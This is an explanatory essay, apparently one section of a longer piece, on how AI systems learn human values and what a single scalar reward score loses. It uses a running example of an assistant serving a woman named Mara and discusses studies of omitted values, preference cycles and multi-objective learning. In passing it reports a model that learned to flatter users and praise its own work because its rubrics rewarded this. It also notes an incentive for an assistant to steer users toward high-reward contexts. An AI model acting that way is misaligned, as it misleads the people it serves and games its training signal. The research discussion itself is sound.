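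Changing how much weight a language model gives one value can also change the weight it gives others. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) asked four models to judge actions in thousands of everyday situations, each of which supported or violated some value. They grouped the values into the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten families, such as security, power and hedonism. They then repeated the questions with a few examples in the prompt, meant to make a model favour security more or one of three other values less.

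They measured whether the shifts in different values rose and fell together across situations. They report that interventions with similar effects on the target value can differ in how much they move other values along with it. For instance, with two examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-4B each shifted by 0.07 on one of the targets, but the measure of joint movement was 0.15 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.11 for Qwen3-4B.

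The differences are modest. Across all 48 combinations of model, value and number of examples in these prompting tests, joint movement stayed between 0.09 and 0.15, while the effect on the target ranged from −0.18 to 0.83. The measure also treats all joint movement as undesirable, even when it is welcome. Mara, for example, would probably not mind if an assistant that learned to care more about her promises also became more honest with her. Still, the study gives developers a good reason to measure values they weren't trying to change.

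### A value missing from the score

Suppose the assistant's score covers Mara's income and her visits but omits her friends, because none of the comparisons involved them. If she writes three plans for the month and the assistant picks the best, she will probably still see her friends, since she would have made time for them in all three. But if the assistant can build any plan, the highest-scoring one will have no evenings with friends, because they add nothing to the score and take time from things that do.

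We can suppose that the assistant chooses among plans drawn at random from a large collection, in which the score and the omitted value both follow a bell curve. The two compete for her time, so we assume their correlation is −0.5.

| Number of plans it chooses from | Average score of the chosen plan | Average omitted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | −1.6 |

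The numbers are standard deviations from the average plan. The harder the assistant searches, the worse things get for her friends. With a correlation of zero, the omitted value would stay at its average, and with a positive one it would improve. So the harm from leaving a value out depends on whether it competes with what the score rewards and on how hard the system optimises. The usual penalty on drifting too far from the starting model limits the optimisation.

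In the experiment with Anthropic's data, the reward models judged answers poorly on the value left out of their training. The model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer slightly more often than not, and the one trained only on harmlessness judged helpfulness no better than chance. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a chatbot against either model, so they didn't measure how much worse optimisation would make these errors.

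Systems that developers have optimised provide some evidence that values missing from the training signal can be lost. The model that learned to flatter users and praise its own work did so because its rubrics rewarded this and didn't penalise it. Huang and colleagues note that language models trained with general preference models tend to write longer answers, so they used a test that corrects for length. Brevity is a minor value, but the example suggests that replacing the single score with something richer doesn't protect values that are missing from the data. A rising score doesn't show how much of a missing value has been lost, because the score doesn't measure that value.

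### How much a single score loses

A defender of scalar rewards can accept these examples and reply that real data rarely look like them. Xing's analysis of 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, is good evidence for this reply. The cyclic part of the log odds, which no single score can represent, made up 4.2% of the total variation. Chance alone would have produced about 2.5%, so a single score is unlikely to fit perfectly (p = 0.008).

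But the best single score lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. For Mara's three holidays, the loss is 0.082 bits, or 24 times as much. The evidence for circles also weakens if ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Any circles that exist may come from combining different voters and different questions.

Richer reward models don't gain much on standard tests. Huang and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model on the same data and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model usually picks the best of four answers. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base, the Bradley–Terry model scored 70.10%, the general preference model 70.08% and their combined model 70.95%. With the smaller Gemma 2B, the combined model beat Bradley–Terry by 1.7 points.

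They put particular weight on the part of the test with several equally good answers, where the combined model scored 74.51% and the other two 73.53%. All the scores on that part are whole multiples of 1/102, which is also the size of the lead, so the lead may come from a single question. Huang and colleagues also found signs that the circular part of their model had learned some ordinary ranking information, so the model's better scores may not reflect circular preferences.

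The gains were larger in a language model trained with the reward models. Its win rate on a set of hard prompts was 46.8% with the combined model and 40.9% with Bradley–Terry. A small difference in accuracy on a fixed test may therefore understate the effect on the final system. But this is only one set of experiments, part of the difference in win rate came from a new training method, and other language models judged the responses.

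Even some critics of fixed value functions accept a version of the defender's reply. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed formal object can keep a highly autonomous system aligned, but grants that one is often adequate for tools with a limited task and outside monitoring. For example, if the score used to book Mara's trains is slightly wrong about how she trades price against comfort, she will rarely end up with anything worse than a fare a few pounds higher or an uncomfortable seat.

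These results are much less reassuring about her job. Averages over many comparisons can hide a few serious failures. Chatbot Arena's loss of 0.0034 bits is about what we would see if 96% of comparisons fitted one scale perfectly and 4% formed cycles, as in the holiday example. Xing also left out ties, which were 31% of the votes in the original data. This is normal when studying who wins, but people who can't rank two answers may well press the tie button, so the remaining votes are a poor place to look for preferential gaps.

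How serious an error is also depends on the kind of misfit that caused it. If Mara has a preferential gap between the improved job and staying, an assistant that picks the job hasn't given her anything she ranks lower, but it has made a decision she would have wanted to make herself, for a reason she doesn't accept. If she has two frames of mind, the assistant can do worse and choose full-time work when the four-day week was much better for her. In both cases, her comparisons may be split almost evenly. To find out more, the assistant could ask again with £500 added to one option, then ask what she was thinking about when she answered.

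## Ways to learn values without reducing them to one number

Mara's assistant could let her say that she can't rank two options, which would be quicker than finding out by repeating the question with £500 added. It could also learn a separate score for each of her values, keep several utility functions instead of one, or model how she arrives at her preferences. Each method keeps information that a single score loses, but there is little evidence so far about how well most of them work.

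### Four answers instead of two

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) treat a person's indecision between two options as information. Researchers often discard such pairs. Here, people can give one of four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equal, or they can't be compared. Each option has a list of scores, one per value. The designer sets the number of values, and the learner works out the scores.

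For two values, let a and b be the first option's leads over the second. The model gives each answer a strength:

first better: (a + b) / 2

second better: −(a + b) / 2

equal: α

cannot compare: β + γ × |a − b| / √2

The probability of an answer is exp(its strength) divided by the sum of exp(strength) over all four answers. The numbers α and β represent how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ is the person's sensitivity to conflict. With one value and only the first two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

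The table applies the model to Mara's earlier scores for prosperity and family, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

| Comparison | Leads | First better | Second better | Equal | Cannot compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An option that is better on both values, against one that is worse on both | 4 and 4 | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Job, against staying | 4 and −4 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| Improved job, against staying | 4.1 and −4 | 5% | 4% | 12% | 79% |
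| Improved job, against job | 0.1 and 0 | 18% | 17% | 47% | 18% |

The extra £500 hardly affects her answer about staying, as the small-improvement argument requires. The last row is less convincing, because Mara would always prefer the same job with more money, but in the model her most likely answer is that the two jobs are equal. Like Bradley–Terry, the model assumes that small differences are hard to notice.

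The main theorem about the learned scores shows that, given enough varied comparisons, the learner can recover a + b, because the odds of "first better" against "second better" depend only on that sum. From the "cannot compare" answers, it can recover γ × |a − b|, but not γ and the gap separately. For example, leads of 4 and −4 with γ = 0.5 produce exactly the same answers as leads of 2 and −2 with γ = 1. The learner also can't tell which scores belong to prosperity and which to family. With three or more values, infinitely many sets of scores fit the answers equally well, even if the learner knows γ.

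So the model still contains a single overall score, the sum of the separate scores, and a designer could maximise only that. Drago and colleagues instead use the separate scores to find plans that can't be improved on one value without doing worse on another. With two values, if the learned model reproduces a person's answers exactly, any plan that maximises a weighted sum of the learned scores also maximises some weighted sum of the true scores. With three values, this guarantee becomes approximate when the weights are far from equal, and with more than three, very little is guaranteed.

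Training is also harder. If one option leads by 4 on one value and trails by 4 on another, "cannot compare" should be a likely answer, and it should remain likely if the two values are swapped. It should not be likely at the midpoint between these cases, where the options tie on both values. Drago and colleagues prove that, because of this symmetry, no sensible model of the four answers has a convex training problem, so training can get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. For two values, they offer a procedure that avoids this. Otherwise, their bound on the error includes a term that doesn't shrink with more data and grows with the share of "cannot compare" answers, so the guarantee is weakest for the people who most need that answer.

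In their only experiment, a robot on a 25-square grid gets rewards for standing in one corner and for being near the top row, and a penalty for being next to an obstacle. In each of ten runs, a simulated person answered 5,000 comparisons exactly as the model predicts, and the researchers gave the learner the correct γ. With only the corner and top-row rewards, the learner recovered both patterns well. When the obstacles were present, it wrongly included part of their penalty in the other two scores, as the theorem would lead us to expect.

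Real people may say "cannot compare" because a question is ambiguous or they lack information, and the model leaves out those cases. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, hiding the payoffs produced many "don't know" answers. A learner that treated those answers as signs of conflicting values would infer conflicts that people don't have.

### A separate score for each value

Developers can ask annotators about each value directly instead of inferring values from overall comparisons. An annotator compares the same two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and each set of labels trains its own reward model. A person or a rule combines the scores later. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using different weights in different contexts, which a user could set by choosing a mode.

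Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment with Anthropic's data gives some support for this, since each model trained on one value was more accurate on that value than the model trained on both. But the experiment compared reward models, not chatbots, so it doesn't show that a chatbot trained with separate scores would behave better.

Asking about each value separately multiplies the number of labels needed, and it only covers values that someone thought to list. The weights are also harder to interpret than they look. A Bradley–Terry scale measures how consistently people choose, so if annotators agree more about harmlessness than about helpfulness, the harmlessness scores will be further apart. Equal weights would then favour harmlessness, even though nobody decided that it matters more.

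If a person will weigh the values against each other, the system can first remove every option that another beats on all of them. This works well for a few values but poorly for many, because too many options remain. If Mara had 1,000 plans for next year with random, independent scores, about 7 would remain on average with two values, 29 with three and 157 with five, which is too many for her to consider. Even more would remain if the values conflicted.

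Wang describes a case in which people had good reason to combine values late. Bertsimas and colleagues used US registry data to simulate hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers. One rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor's hospital. The researchers recorded each rule's effects on total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distances and the severity of the cases treated. They showed which rules were worse than another rule on these measures and left the choice among the rest to policy-makers. The chosen rule then ranks patients automatically, so nobody has to debate the weights while an organ is waiting.

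If a system adds up its rewards across contexts, changing the weights by context can give it a reason to influence which contexts arise. For example, if Mara's assistant typically earns 5 points for booking a train and 3 for career advice, it has an incentive to steer her towards asking about trains. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving the system preferences only between histories with the same sequence of contexts, and preferential gaps (no preference either way) between all others. They build on Thornley's idea for designing AI systems that don't resist shutdown, and acknowledge that nobody knows how to engineer such preferences at scale.

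### Asking when utility functions disagree

An assistant with several utility functions can act when they all agree and ask Mara when they don't. Wang has proposed, but not tested, using several reward models this way. The proposal draws on the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a conflicted person to a jury whose members hold different but permissible rankings.

To do this, the assistant has to find out which functions belong in the set. If it already has scores for prosperity and family, it can narrow down the weights by asking Mara a few times, with a different salary each time, whether she would take the job or stay.

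| Job's prosperity score | Mara's answer | What this implies about the weight on prosperity |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | Staying | All her weights are below 0.62 |
| 7 | Can't say | At least one is above 0.57 |
| 9.8 | Can't say | At least one is below 0.41 |
| 10.2 | The job | All her weights are above 0.39 |

Her range therefore starts between 0.39 and 0.41 and ends between 0.57 and 0.62. With only two buttons, the assistant would have had to infer the range from how often she changed her mind.

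This method requires Mara to answer more questions. If the leads on prosperity and family are independent and follow the same bell curve, changing the weight within the range 0.4 to 0.6 changes which option ranks higher in about 13% of random pairs. An assistant that made 200 such choices a day would consult her about 25 times. Narrowing the range to 0.45 to 0.55 would halve the number of questions, but only by ignoring some of her indecision.

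Better questions can help when the disagreement comes from ignorance. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot watches a person demonstrate a task, such as carrying a mug of coffee past a laptop and another person, and estimates which features the demonstrator paid attention to. It keeps what it learned about those features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. It then asks the demonstrator to compare movements that differ in the neglected features, and explains what to focus on. In simulations, starting from these corrected beliefs beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with people, both the corrected beliefs and the explanations improved what the robot learned.

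Mara's assistant could use this method to detect that it has learned a lot about her income and almost nothing about her friends. But if Mara follows the instruction to focus on one feature and compares two plans only by how often she sees her friends, her answer doesn't show how she would trade that time against money. The assistant's model then has to infer the weight of friendship from how consistently she answers, which isn't the same as how much her friends matter to her.

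The method also learns one set of weights and treats all uncertainty about them as missing information. If Mara has a preferential gap, more questions won't remove it, though she may pick an option just to end the questions. An assistant that allows for gaps should stop asking once she understands the options and still can't rank them. It can then explain what she would gain and lose, and leave the decision to her.

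### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a system should model that process instead of starting from the preferences. Few researchers take this approach. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in for them.

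In the model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, a person first evaluates the options separately by each concept that matters to her. She then commensurates, combining these evaluations into a ranking as far as she can in that context. Finally, she decides what to do, even if the ranking is incomplete.

| Stage | Booking a train | Answering the job offers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | One train costs £30 and takes two hours; another costs £22 and takes three | Both jobs pay more than staying, and the improved job pays the most; only staying keeps the weekly visits |
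| Commensurate | At £10 an hour, the trains cost her £50 and £52 in total | The improved job is better than the plain job; neither is ranked against staying |
| Decide | Book the faster train | Turn down the plain job and leave the other two to Mara |

A single reward function could handle the trains, but for the job offers it would need an exchange rate that Mara doesn't have. The three stages can also represent her refusal to skip a visit for £80. She can value both and still decline to put them on one scale.

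Evaluating an option can require understanding a concept such as a promise, not just looking up a feature. Whether a plan keeps Mara's promise depends on what she said, what her father understood and whether he has since released her from it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply a rough understanding of such concepts, as part of a more structured model of how people decide.

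This added detail allows more possible explanations for the same choice. When Mara skips a visit after a hard week, she may see less value in going, give more weight to rest, or fail to do what she thinks best. An assistant can't tell from her behaviour alone which explanation is right. It would have to ask her, and people don't always explain their own choices accurately. The paper offers the three stages as a description of human decisions and doesn't test a system that learns them.

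### The standards of a role

Even a perfect model of how Mara decides wouldn't settle what the assistant should do when she has no ranking of her options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow the standards of its role. For a general assistant, this means acting as a good assistant would. It should admit uncertainty about a person's values and help her understand a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. It should also let her values change without manipulating them, and it may refuse to harm other people.

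This approach uses judgements about whether a system meets the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already collect such judgements but call them preferences. An annotator who marks the more helpful of two answers is judging how well each does its job, which may have little to do with what she wants for herself. Developers can also write principles and train a language model to criticise and revise its own answers by them, as in constitutional AI.

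A scalar reward can represent much of this, because the number then only has to measure how well the assistant behaves, not how good Mara's life would be.

Wang objects that the standards of a role can also lead to incommensurable options. If Mara asks the assistant to tell her father that she is ill when she is only tired, loyalty to her conflicts with honesty towards him, and the ideal of a good assistant may not determine which matters more. The objection is correct, but the role still removes many hard choices. A good assistant has to judge whether to send the message, but it doesn't need a view on whether Mara should move.

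### Ends and means

An AI assistant may understand a preference better if it knows what purpose the preference serves. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that a system can infer many of a person's values from their other values. We can predict that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we have never seen them avoid one, because we assume they care about their health. Similarly, if someone gets a flu vaccination, we can infer that they want to avoid flu and predict other things they will do to avoid it.

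The proposal divides the value of an outcome into what it is worth in itself and what it contributes to other ends. If an outcome o affects one other outcome x, then in simplified form

V(o) = r(o) + [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)]

where r(o) is the value of o in itself and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. If o affects several outcomes, we add a term for each.

Suppose Mara gives a higher salary a value of 1 in itself, and values being able to pay for her father's care 10 more than not being able to. She thinks the higher salary would raise her chance of being able to pay from 30% to 80%, so the salary is worth 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 to her. If the council agrees to cover the care, her father's care no longer depends on the salary, and the salary's value falls to 1. An assistant that had learned only that the salary is worth 6 would keep recommending the job.

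The structure can also make some conflicts easier to resolve. If Mara wants both the money and the visits partly for her father's sake, she can compare how much each would help him. That comparison leaves out what she values for other reasons, such as keeping her word.

de Font-Reaulx goes further and calls it false that human values are irreducibly complex. The argument doesn't establish this, because a person can have many ultimate ends even if most of their other values are means to them. Wanting tigers to survive, one of the paper's own examples of a value, isn't obviously a means to anything else. The criticism that inverse reinforcement learning confuses ends with means also seems overstated. In tasks with many steps, the standard method already separates the reward for a state from the value of getting there, provided that it has a good model of what the person expects to happen.

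The main difficulty is getting that model, because the assistant has to learn Mara's beliefs as well as her values and decide what to do when a preference depends on a false belief. The paper doesn't report any experiments. Its formula also gives every value a single number, so it can explain Mara's preferences but can't represent a gap in them unless designers combine it with a list of scores or a set of utility functions.

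### Whether acting sets a price

Whichever method it uses, the assistant eventually has to act. If it accepts the job on Mara's behalf, she will earn more and see her father half as often. A critic could say that the assistant has put a price on the visits after all, and that the more complicated methods only hide the number.

But one choice doesn't show how much money the visits are worth to Mara. Even if accepting the job expressed a preference, it would show only that she values the lost visits less than the extra money. If the assistant picked the job because neither option was better, the choice doesn't show even that. Someone who valued the visits and the raise equally would switch as soon as her present employer offered another £500. Mara could reasonably switch or not, as long as she follows Thornley's rule about options she has already turned down.

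However, leaving the choice to Mara isn't always neutral. If the offer expires on Friday while the assistant is still waiting for her answer, she stays by default. The assistant should tell her about the deadline and ask what to do if she can't decide in time.

The critic has a better case when a system acts alone, quickly and often. In Wang's example, a self-driving car chooses its path many times a minute by minimising a weighted sum of penalties related to safety, comfort, progress and other objectives. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights represent a defensible judgement about who should bear which risks. Yet the car can't hand every hard choice to the driver, because that would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car.

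Repeated choices are also a reason to use a single rate. Suppose Mara considers any rate from £5 to £15 reasonable for an hour of her time. On Monday the assistant pays £14 extra for a train that saves an hour, and on Tuesday it refuses to pay £6 extra for the same saving. Each choice is reasonable on its own. But if it had refused on Monday and paid on Tuesday, she would have saved the same hour for £8 less. That is better at every rate in her range, so even a set of utility functions rules out the assistant's pattern when it is used to compare whole weeks, though it allows any constant rate in that range.

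So an assistant that makes many similar choices should usually stick to one rate, even if no rate is uniquely correct. The critic is right that somebody must choose the rate and that the choice matters, since Mara will spend longer on trains at £5 an hour than at £15. She can choose it in advance, as policy-makers can choose a rule for allocating livers. Agreeing to £10 an hour for trains doesn't commit her to a price for visiting her father.

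### The practical case for a single score

A list of someone's preferences between every pair of 1,000 options would need 499,500 entries, and it wouldn't help with a new option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise scalar rewards but accept that reward and utility functions are useful partly because they are compact. If the assistant values time at £10 an hour, for example, it can rank any number of trains, including one that the railway adds tomorrow.

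These advantages matter less when the alternative is a small set of utility functions. A range from £5 to £15 needs only two numbers, and it also applies to new trains. It leaves some pairs unranked, but those may be the pairs Mara has no view on.

A single score has a clearer advantage in being easier to optimise. The training program can make the higher-scoring of two answers more likely, unless they tie. With separate scores, one answer may be more helpful and the other safer, so the program needs a further rule to choose between them. Developers can train a different model for each set of weights on the scores, or one model that takes the weights as an input, but they then have to check that model's behaviour under many weights. A set of utility functions gives no direction for pairs on which the functions disagree.

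For many tasks, the extra work would bring very little benefit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say people usually know how to weigh one value against another in tasks such as buying groceries, planning travel and solving maths homework. If the system can act only within such a task, Mara can correct a slightly wrong weight next time.
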